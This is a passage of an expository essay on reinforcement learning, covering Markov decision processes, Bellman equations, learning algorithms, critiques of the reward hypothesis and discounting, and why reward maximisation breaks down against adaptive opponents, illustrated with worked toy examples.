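# Maximising expected future reward in reinforcement learning, and where it fails against opponents who respond

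## What does a reinforcement-learning agent maximise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program is called the agent, everything it interacts with is its environment, and the score is the reward. A programmer who wants an agent to play chess might give it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment, and let it learn which moves work by trial and error. In supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, every training example includes the correct answer. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward only for the action it took, so it has to try other actions to find out whether they work better.

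The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), came out of operations research in the 1950s. Its agent maximises the expected discounted sum of future rewards. The model handles chance well, including dice, slipping wheels and fluctuating demand. However, it assumes that the environment does not change its behaviour in response to the agent, and opponents in games and wars do.

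### States, actions and the objective

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A "slippery corridor" has three cells in a row: L, M and R. The agent can step left or right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent slips and stays where it is. Entering R earns a reward of 1, the only reward available, and ends the task.

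An MDP has five main parts. A state describes the agent's situation, which in the corridor is the cell it occupies. An action is a choice open to the agent, here left or right. The transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the corridor, P(M | L, right) is 0.8 and P(L | L, right) is 0.2. The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for each such transition. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed; in the corridor it is 0.9. An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states and actions.

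"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. This is less restrictive than it looks, because the modeller decides what counts as a state. If the corridor floor grew more slippery with every crossing, the cell alone would no longer be enough to predict the next step, but the cell together with a count of crossings would be. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that putting the entire past into the state always restores the property. The resulting state space may be far too large to work with.

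When the agent cannot see the state, it has to act on its history of observations or on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of an object in one of two rooms and a sensor that is right 85% of the time. If the rooms start out equally likely, one reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The belief summarises everything useful in the readings, so the agent can treat it as the state. The problem is then an MDP again, but with a continuum of states.

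A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a stationary policy does not change over time. "Always step right" is both. Once the policy meets the transition probabilities, the two together produce a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, which differs from run to run because of chance. The return from step t onwards is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

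Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The objective is the average of this quantity over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, counted from the first step:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γᵗ is its weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step of delay, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. This discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours early rewards. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and E is the expectation, which averages over trajectories in proportion to their probability. That probability depends on the starting state and on randomness in the policy and the environment. The agent controls only the policy π, and its problem is to find the π that maximises J.

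Suppose the agent starts in L and always steps right. With probability 0.64 it never slips, the reward arrives on the second step, and the return is 0.9. With probability 0.256 it slips exactly once, and the return is 0.81. As we add trajectories with more slips, the sum of the returns, each weighted by its probability, approaches 0.8566. Listing trajectories like this is impractical for anything much larger than three cells, and the theory of MDPs is largely a way to avoid it.

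### Value functions and the Bellman equation

The value function Vπ(s) gives each state s a number, the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows policy π. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first in state s and follows π afterwards. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains the two functions with chess. V scores a position for a player with a fixed way of playing, and Q scores the position together with the move the player is about to make.

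Returns have a convenient structure. Everything after the first reward in Gₜ is just the next return, discounted once:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁

Averaging both sides shows that the value of a state under π equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This step relies on the Markov property, which makes the expected return from s′ the same however the agent reached s′.

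Now let V∗(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from s. An agent that takes action a and behaves as well as possible from then on can expect

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best it can do in s is to take the action with the largest such number, so V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a). Substituting one line into the other gives the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

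V∗(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′) ]

There is one such equation for every state, and the unknowns are the states' values. Together, the equations restate a problem about whole futures as a set of conditions that each cover only one step.

In the corridor V∗(R) is 0, since nothing more happens there. At M, stepping right gives

V∗(M) = 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × V∗(M)) = 0.8 + 0.18 V∗(M),

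and therefore V∗(M) = 0.8 / 0.82 = 0.9756. The unknown appears on both sides because a slip puts the agent back where it was. At L, a successful step earns nothing at once but leads to M:

V∗(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9756 + 0.18 V∗(L),

which gives V∗(L) = 0.8566, the same number as the long sum over slips. Both calculations took for granted that right is the better action. At M, stepping left would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8566 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9756, or about 0.79, so it is. An agent that keeps stepping right reaches R sooner or later with certainty, and without discounting both cells would be worth exactly 1. The whole shortfall is the cost of delay.

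### Why repetition finds the answer

Solving the Bellman equation by hand is impractical for large problems, and the maximum in the equation rules out the usual methods for linear systems. Value iteration is the simplest alternative. It starts with any guess for the values, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. The right-hand side can be treated as an operator T that turns one list of values into another, and V∗ is the list that T leaves unchanged. For the corridor, starting with every value at zero gives the following.

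| Round | V(L) | V(M) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9756 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8566 |
| 2 | 0.5760 | 0.9440 | 0.2806 |
| 3 | 0.7834 | 0.9699 | 0.0733 |
| 4 | 0.8393 | 0.9746 | 0.0173 |
| 5 | 0.8528 | 0.9754 | 0.0038 |

After one round, only M, the cell next to the reward, has a positive value. L gets a positive value in the second round, when it is updated from M's.

This holds beyond the example because T is a γ-contraction, which means that if two lists of values differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one application of T. Rawat's proof uses two observations. The first is that two maxima can never differ by more than the largest gap on a single action, so the "max" in the Bellman equation cannot enlarge a difference. For example, if two sets of scores for the same two actions are (3, 5) and (4.5, 4), their maxima differ by 0.5, while the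 scores for the individual actions differ by 1.5 and 1. The second is that, for any one action in one state, the immediate reward is the same under both lists and cancels in the subtraction. This leaves γ times a weighted average of the differences at the possible next states, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem (1922), a contraction of this kind leaves exactly one list unchanged, and any starting list converges to that one when the contraction is applied repeatedly. After k rounds, the error is at most γᵏ times the original error. In the corridor, the error is well below this bound.

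When γ is close to 1, the bound shrinks slowly, and often the error does too. In Rawat's two-state example, an owner must decide whether to keep or replace a machine that is either good or worn. Bringing the error below 0.01 takes 6 rounds at γ = 0.5, 59 at γ = 0.9 and 847 at γ = 0.99. The policy can settle much earlier than the value estimates. At γ = 0.9, the best policy (keep a good machine, replace a worn one) appears in the second round and does not change again.

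### Why one fixed rule is enough

Given V∗, we can obtain a policy by taking, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. This greedy policy is deterministic, depends only on the current state, and uses the same rule at every step. In a finite MDP, no policy can do better, even one that randomises or remembers its whole history.

The course notes *The Fundamental Theorem* prove this in two parts. The first compares the greedy policy with other policies that depend only on the current state. If an agent acts greedily for one step and collects the best achievable value from there on, its total value is still the best achievable. The same is true if it acts greedily for k steps first, for any k. As k grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of everything after step k towards zero, so the value of the greedy policy itself must equal the best achievable value.

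Memory does not increase the expected return an agent can achieve. Each pair of state and action has a total, which is the sum over all steps of the discounted probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action. The expected return is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its reward, so two policies with the same totals have the same expected return. For any policy with memory and any fixed starting state, a memoryless policy can produce the same totals by choosing the actions in each state in the same overall proportions.

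Randomising doesn't increase expected reward either, because the value of mixing actions in a state is a weighted average of their Q-values, which cannot exceed the largest of those values. So there is always an optimal policy that can be written as a table with one action per state. In the corridor, the table lists "right" for both L and M.

With 10 actions and 100 states there are still 10¹⁰⁰ possible tables, too many to check one by one. Value iteration and related methods need a number of operations that grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ).

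### Learning from samples

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards as inputs. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only its experience, a sequence of transitions in which it was in state s, took action a, received reward r and moved to state s′. It can use two families of methods to pursue the same objective from these samples.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each transition moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

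Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate η sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Suppose all the corridor's entries start at 0 and η is 0.5. When the agent first steps from M into R, the entry for (M, right) rises to 0.5. If it next steps from L to M, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the entry for (L, right) rises to 0.225. Averaged over many transitions, the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q, so the estimates settle where that equation holds. The agent must keep trying actions that currently look inferior, for instance by acting at random in a small fraction of steps. Murphy states that the table is guaranteed to converge to Q∗ if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Large problems need a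 neural network in place of the table, and the guarantee no longer holds because each update also changes the network's other estimates, including those used to compute the targets. The estimates can then grow without limit. The deep Q-network (DQN), which outperformed people at various Atari video games, addressed this in practice by computing its targets from an older, frozen copy of the network.

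Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network with parameters θ, so J becomes a function of θ, and the method climbs it by small steps in the direction of steepest increase. The difficulty is that J depends on an environment whose probabilities the agent does not know. But the probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish on differentiation, which leaves

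∇J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The agent can estimate this by running its current policy and recording what happens. Actions that preceded high returns become more probable, and actions that preceded low ones become less probable. Estimates from a single run are noisy, since a good return may be due more to luck than to any particular action, and Murphy names this high variance as the main weakness of the approach. A common remedy is to subtract an estimate of the state's value from the return, so that an action becomes more probable only if it does better than usual from that state. Methods that learn this estimate alongside the policy are called actor-critic methods. Policy gradients have the advantage of handling continuous actions, such as steering angles, easily. For many common kinds of policy, they also provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves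 but that need not be the best one.

Developers train language models on the same objective. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is a score for the answer. The score may come from a second model fitted to human judgements or, for many problems in mathematics and coding, from a program that checks the answer. Because every answer ends, γ can be 1. Many of the algorithms in Murphy's chapter on the subject are policy-gradient methods.

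### The assumption of a fixed environment

All these results assume that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) depend only on the current state and action. They do not change over time or with the agent's identity, policy or history. In the corridor, for example, the agent slips one time in five whether it has stepped right a thousand times or never. The environment can have any degree of randomness, as long as these probabilities stay fixed.

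The arguments above all assume that the environment's rules stay fixed. In the contraction proof, the rewards cancelled because the same rule applied to both lists of values. Q-learning blends old transitions with new ones, which makes sense only if both come from the same rules. The policy gradient could drop the environment's terms because changing θ does not alter them. Adding information to the state can remove some apparent exceptions, as the count of crossings did for the worn floor. It does not help if the environment reacts to the policy itself, for example because someone has studied the agent and prepared for it. An opponent with a frozen policy is part of the environment, so the theory applies unchanged, but Garrido-Merchán notes that this treatment fails when the opponent is also learning.

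Four terms from game theory help describe problems with a second decision-maker, and rock-paper-scissors, played for one point a round, illustrates them all. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. It would be general-sum if both players lost a point after every draw, since both could then lose in the same round. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper, which gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. The game also has imperfect information, meaning that players cannot see everything relevant to their decision, because both choose at the same time without knowing the other's choice.

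## Why an expected, discounted sum, and what does it leave out?

The objective J(π) adds up rewards, gives later ones less weight and averages over random outcomes. All three choices make the mathematics easier, and each excludes some goals that people plausibly have.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. The computer scientist John McCarthy had defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and Sutton gave nearly the same definition in an interview on AIhub. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the hypothesis and McCarthy's definition together imply that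 solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

In 2021 Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made a bolder claim, that "reward is enough". They argued that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as means of maximising reward. On this view, an agent that maximises reward in a sufficiently general setting would become generally intelligent. The reward hypothesis concerns only which goals a reward can express, and that question has a mathematical answer once someone defines a goal.

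Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward function and a discount can represent such a preference if it satisfies five conditions, and only then. They have also published a computer-checked version of the proof. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

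- Completeness: for any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than a lottery with the same odds between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

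These four already guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h, such that better lotteries have higher expected utility. A designer could turn this into a reward by paying the agent, at each step, the change in utility which that step brought about. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas a Markov reward depends only on the latest step. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. It requires that putting the same step x in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(x), whatever the two histories are. Utility then has the form

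u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h),

which is the recursion for returns from the previous section, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Anyone who doubts the hypothesis can ask which of the theorem's conditions a reasonable goal might violate. Completeness is an obvious candidate, because someone may be unable to rank justice against mercy and still not regard them as equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the one the hypothesis was meant to capture.

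Goals with a hard limit can violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should earn as much as possible while keeping its chance of a collision at or below 10%. Route A earns 5 and never leads to a collision. Route B earns 10 but leads to one 15% of the time, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all. If it plans to take B, its chance of a collision is 7.5%, which is within the limit, and its average earnings are 5, compared with 2.5 for A. B is now better, even though both routes were combined with the same third option, staying at home, at the same odds. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one expected sum while keeping others within bounds. Engineers often set goals like this, so I think the violation matters in practice.

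Silver and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they preferred this general approach to separate methods for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that preference. A weighted combination does require the designer to fix a rate of exchange between objectives, such as how much extra earnings would offset one collision, while a hard limit has no such rate.

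### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead of outcomes. In their setting, a designer knows the environment and picks out a set of acceptable policies. They prove that for some of these sets, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

One of their counterexamples has only two states and two actions. An agent alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. It must press red in one room and blue in the other, but either room can be the red one. Let R₁ and B₁ be the total discounted rewards from always pressing red or always pressing blue in room 1, and R₂ and B₂ the same for room 2. The acceptable policies are worth R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. The two acceptable values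 add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones.

Grid worlds offer a more natural example. No Markov reward on the agent's position can express "always move in the same direction" if the designer doesn't care which direction.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none.

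They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. In games, replacing one fixed opponent with another changes the transition probabilities and therefore the environment, so a reward that produces the intended behaviour against one opponent may not do so against another.

Bowling and colleagues trace the button problem to their fifth condition. The right button in room 2 depends on which one the agent pressed in room 1, and the state does not record this. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for each change of colour expresses the task. Another remedy is to replace the single reward number with a list of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that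 the extra power comes from violating at least one of the five conditions.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the expressions of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Its meaning comes from how policies are ranked once an agent combines it with other rewards by some rule, usually a discounted sum.

### Why later rewards count for less

The oldest reason for discounting is impatience. If money earns 1% interest per step, a payment of 1 due at the next step is worth about 0.99 now, so the interest rate gives a discount factor of about 0.99.

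The same formula describes a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. A reward t steps away arrives only if the process has not stopped after t steps, which has probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, the process lasts 100 steps on average.

Discounting is also useful mathematically because it caps every return at the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. Without it, an agent that earns 1 per step forever and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so we can't tell from the totals which is doing better. The contraction argument for value iteration also relied on γ being below 1.

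These reasons for discounting carry little weight in a match of known length, because the total reward is finite without it and a win at the end is worth no less than a win halfway through. Developers often discount anyway, because a smaller γ makes learning easier. For example, the error bound for value iteration takes about ten times as many rounds to shrink by a given factor at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9.

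Discounting gives distant rewards almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.66% of its weight, so a victory worth 100 at that distance counts for 0.66 now, less than a single point available immediately. If the agent can have only one of them, it maximises the objective by taking the point. Raising γ to 0.999 would raise the victory's weight to 61% but slow convergence.

Less extreme delays also change decisions. Suppose one plan wins in 50 steps with probability 0.6 and another wins in 100 steps with probability 0.95. At γ = 0.99 and with a reward of 1 for winning, the quick plan is worth 0.363 and the reliable one 0.348, so the agent picks the plan that loses 40% of the time. An agent that receives −1 for a defeat has a reason to stall, since a defeat 100 steps away counts for only −0.37. This behaviour is a consequence of γ, though a spectator may see it as stubbornness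 or cunning.

A variable discount avoids some of these problems. Bowling and colleagues allow γ to be 1 for every move within a game and 0 at the end, which gives all moves in a game equal weight and keeps the games separate. They also cite Silviu Pitis's earlier result that no single fixed discount can capture every preference we might consider rational.

### Average reward

For tasks that go on indefinitely, there is an alternative without any discount. The agent maximises its long-run average reward per step,

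ρ(π) = lim (1/n) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ ], as n grows without bound.

A worker can choose between a job that pays 1 at every step and a job that pays 20 at the end of every tenth step. The average rewards per step are 1 and 2, so the second job is better in the long run. With γ = 0.8, however, the discounted values at the start are 5 for the first job and about 3 for the second, so a worker who maximises discounted reward picks the first. With γ = 0.99, the second job also has the higher discounted value.

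The counterpart of the Bellman equation, in the form that the online textbook chapter *Average Reward in Reinforcement Learning* gives, is

ρ∗ + h∗(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + h∗(s′) ].

Here ρ∗ is the best achievable average, and h∗(s) measures the advantage of starting in s compared with other states. The equation requires the best average to be the same from every starting state. This condition fails if, for example, an early mistake can trap the agent in a bad region for good.

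The discounted and average-reward objectives converge as γ approaches 1. The discounted value of a state is then roughly ρ/(1 − γ) + h(s), where ρ is the average reward and h(s) is the part that depends on the state. If ρ is 2 and γ is 0.99, the first term is 200 in every state. Only the differences between states matter for choosing actions, and these may be just a few points. A learning algorithm has to estimate the large constant before it can detect them. *Reward Centering* (2024) removes most of the constant by subtracting the observed average from each reward, and finds that this speeds up learning more as γ gets closer to 1.

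Another argument for the average applies when a neural network represents the policy. Such a network usually cannot produce the best action in every state, so the designer must decide how much each state matters. A natural choice is to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends there. The weighted average of the discounted values is then the average reward ρ(π) divided by 1 − γ. The discount factor only rescales this number, so it does not affect which policy is best.

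Average reward is a poor objective for a task with a single payoff. In the slippery corridor every policy has an average of 0, because a single reward of 1 divided by the number of steps approaches 0 as the steps increase. If an agent plays an endless series of matches, its average reward is its number of wins per move, which favours short matches over a high chance of winning each one.

### Risk

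An agent that maximises an expectation is risk-neutral. It is indifferent between a certain return of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, and it prefers the gamble to a certain 49. Risk neutrality makes sense when many similar outcomes add up, as they do for an insurer with thousands of policies. It is harder to defend when the agent acts once and a bad outcome is irreversible.

One way to make an agent cautious is to have it maximise its mean return minus a penalty times the variance of the return. Bowling and colleagues use a two-step example to show that such an agent may need memory. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. If the penalty is 3, the scores are 0.75 and 1, so the second policy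 is better. But that policy depends on the first reward, so an agent that sees only the current state can't follow it unless the state includes that reward. When the agent maximises only expected return in an ordinary MDP, memory never improves the result.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of cases, so at α = 100% it equals the mean. Suppose one policy always returns 5, while another returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The second has the higher mean, 7 against 5. But its CVaR is −20 at the 10% level and −5 at the 20% level, where half of the worst cases return −20 and half return 10. The first policy's CVaR is 5 at both levels, so a cautious agent would choose it.

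An agent can maximise CVaR with mostly standard tools, because

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − E[ max(b − G, 0) ] / α }.

The number b is a trial cut-off, and the expectation is the average amount by which the return G falls short of it. Once b is fixed, the objective is an ordinary expectation, which the agent can maximise if its state includes the return so far and the time elapsed. The remaining step is to search over b. Abel and Ho mention recent work on "stock-augmented" agents, which also track accumulated reward and can pursue goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

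Silver and his co-authors were partly right that a reward can represent attitudes to risk. It can when a risk attitude is a utility for each possible total and the state records that total. The full CVaR ranking doesn't fit this case, because the best cut-off b depends on the whole lottery, and the ranking can violate independence.

CVaR still takes the probabilities as given. Worst-case objectives, which allow an opponent to choose the outcome, need separate treatment.

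### When only the win counts

Suppose a side is one point behind with one move left, and only a win counts. Move A adds 1 point for certain. Move B adds 2 points with probability 0.4 and loses 2 otherwise.

| Move | Final margin | Expected margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 (probability 0.4) or −3 (probability 0.6) | −1.4 | 0.4 |

An agent that maximises its expected margin plays A and never wins, whereas one that maximises its chance of winning plays B. Caution would not help, since an agent that maximises CVaR also plays A. If a draw counted as half a win, A would be the better move, scoring 0.5 to B's 0.4.

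McMillen (2009) studied this problem for robot soccer in *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, after noticing that RoboCup teams played the last minute of a match exactly as they played the first, whatever the score. A thresholded-rewards problem separates the running score from the true reward, which arrives only at the end and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

In McMillen's simplest model, a match lasts 120 steps, and at each step the team chooses one of three plays.

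| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Expected change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Offensive | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

A team that maximises its expected goal difference always chooses the balanced play, because the offensive and defensive plays both concede more goals than they score on average. It wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and draws the rest. The policy that is best for the true reward wins about 50% and loses about 35%. It attacks when the team is well behind and defends when it is well ahead, switching at smaller gaps as time runs out. McMillen also generated 5,000 random variants in which the team was less likely to score than its opponents whichever play it chose. Maximising expected score gave an average true reward of −0.07, while the optimal policies achieved 0.20, which means that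 the weaker team won more often than it lost on average.

No risk setting chosen in advance would produce this behaviour, because the team should seek risk when behind and avoid it when ahead. McMillen instead puts the score and the time remaining into the state. All rewards before the final whistle become 0, and the last step gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The result is again an ordinary MDP, which needs no discount because the number of steps is fixed. In the one-move contest, the state would be "one behind, one move left". With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, move A has a Q-value of 0 and move B has one of 0.4, so maximising the expected sum of rewards now correctly selects B.

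Tracking the time remaining and the goal difference makes the state space larger. McMillen's soccer model has three basic states, but with 120 steps and every possible goal difference there can be up to 43,923. The number of states grows with the square of the match length and in proportion to the largest change in score per step. Because the time remaining falls by one at every step, the algorithm can work backwards from the end of the match and update each state only once. This may still be too slow for long matches with many basic states, so McMillen develops approximations in which the team reconsiders its play less often.

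### Faults of the reward and faults of the formalism

Abel and colleagues distinguish between deciding what the task is and expressing it as a reward. The agent that settles for a draw in the contest does what its designer asked for, but the designer wanted wins and rewarded points, so the remedy is to change the reward. The button task needs a change to the state, because no reward on the two rooms alone would work. With a hard limit on collisions, or with values that nobody can compare, no single reward could reproduce the whole ranking even with a complete record of the past, so here the limitation is in the objective itself.

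I think most complaints that reward maximisation makes agents play badly in contests concern the choice of reward or state. Designers keep choosing the wrong reward for a practical reason. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long match gives a learning agent very little information about which of its actions helped, so designers add smaller rewards for apparent progress, such as points for goals or, in a combat simulation, for destroyed vehicles. The agent may then pursue those at the expense of victory.

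Adding the score to the state does not account for an opponent who adapts. McMillen models the other team with fixed probabilities, so the defensive play concedes a goal in 2% of steps no matter how often the team uses it or how well its opponents know the policy. Opponents who expected a leading team to defend could send more players forward, and the 50% win rate would no longer be guaranteed.

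## What goes wrong when an opponent responds to the agent?

Modelling an opponent who can change tactics requires a second decision-maker, which *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) provided. In Shapley's model, two players choose actions at the same time, and both choices affect what happens next. AI researchers mostly call this a Markov game, the name Littman used when he brought the model to their field in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* describes how Littman wanted to apply Q-learning to a sumo video game and realised that a good player would need some random behaviour to fool its opponent. He thought he was generalising the MDP, but later learned that Shapley's model was older and that the MDP is a Markov game with one player removed.

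### A return for every pair of policies

A Markov game has states and a discount factor, like an MDP, but each player has its own actions and reward. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) and the agent's reward r₁ depend on both the agent's action a₁ and the opponent's action a₂. Both players see the state but choose their actions without seeing each other's current choice. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, Shapley's games had a chance of ending at every step. This has the same effect as a discount factor.

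The agent's expected return now depends on two policies:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σ γᵗ r₁(sₜ, a₁ₜ, a₂ₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The agent chooses only π₁, so "maximise J" is an incomplete instruction until someone specifies π₂.

Suppose a convoy can take a north road or a south road, and an ambusher waits on one of them. The convoy earns 10 for taking the north road and 6 for taking the south, but nothing if it meets the ambusher.

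| | Ambusher in the north | Ambusher in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 0 | 10 |
| Convoy goes south | 6 | 0 |

If the ambusher waits in the north with probability q, the convoy earns 10(1 − q) on average by taking the north road and 6q by taking the south road. North is better when q is below 0.625, and south is better when q is above it. The convoy cannot rank the roads without some assumption about q.

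The same is true of most games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, write that an agent can optimise expected return directly only given a particular opponent or a distribution of opponents. Finding this distribution, they add, may be impractical or impossible, and it may not exist. A guess would make the problem well defined, but the answer would depend on the guess. If half of all ambushers wait in the north, the north road earns an average of 5 and the south road 3. If three-quarters do, the north road earns 2.5 and the south road 4.5.

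We may learn little about an agent from a high return. In a two-state game that Garrido-Merchán works through, a fixed policy has an expected return of 6.71 against one opponent but −1.26 against an opponent that plays a best response to it.

### An opponent with a frozen policy

Suppose the convoy trains against an ambusher who waits in the north 30% of the time and in the south otherwise. The expected reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the north road and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the south road, so the convoy learns to go north every time. Going north is best as long as the ambusher keeps to this habit.

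The general argument treats the opponent's choice as one more random event. If π₂ is fixed, we can average over it:

P̃(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. The expected reward r̃(s, a₁) is an average of the same kind. The new probabilities add up to 1 and depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so together with r̃ they define an MDP.

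This MDP gives every policy the same return as the game does. In both, the agent starts in the same state and chooses its actions in the same way, and the next state has the same probability P̃. Each sequence of states and agent's actions therefore has the same probability in both models, and the expected reward at each step is also the same. So J(π₁, π₂) is the ordinary return of π₁ in the MDP for every π₁, and the MDP's optimal policy is a best response to π₂. The usual guarantees for value iteration and Q-learning apply.

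Garrido-Merchán extends the result to opponents with a finite memory by making that memory part of the state. For example, an ambusher might always wait on the road the convoy used last. This ambusher responds to every trip, but by a fixed rule, so the convoy only has to include its last road in the state. The best policy is then to alternate roads, which earns 10 and 6 in turn and avoids every ambush. If the agent cannot observe the opponent's memory, it has to act on a belief about that memory, as in any problem with a hidden state.

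An opponent can react to the agent without violating the theory's assumptions. Those assumptions fail when the opponent's rule for choosing actions changes and the agent's state does not record the change. In principle, even a learning program is a fixed rule with a very large memory, and the agent could treat the program's parameters as a hidden state. But the agent rarely knows the learning rule, and the opponent may be trying to model the agent in the same way.

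### An opponent who learns

The ambusher eventually notices that the convoy always goes north, and starts to wait there every day. The convoy's earnings drop from 7 to 0, even though the roads and payoffs haven't changed. Both P̃ and r̃ depend on the ambusher's policy, π₂, so the convoy faces a different MDP whenever that policy changes. This is called non-stationarity. If both sides learn at once, each keeps changing the problem that the other is trying to solve.

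Stored experience then becomes misleading. Suppose the convoy estimates each road's value as the average reward from all past trips on it, and has 1,000 trips on each road from before the change. Its estimates are 7 for the north road and 1.8 for the south, so it keeps going north. After 1,000 ambushes in a row, its estimate for the north road is still 3.5. That estimate falls below 1.8 only after 2,889 ambushes, even though the south road now earns 6.

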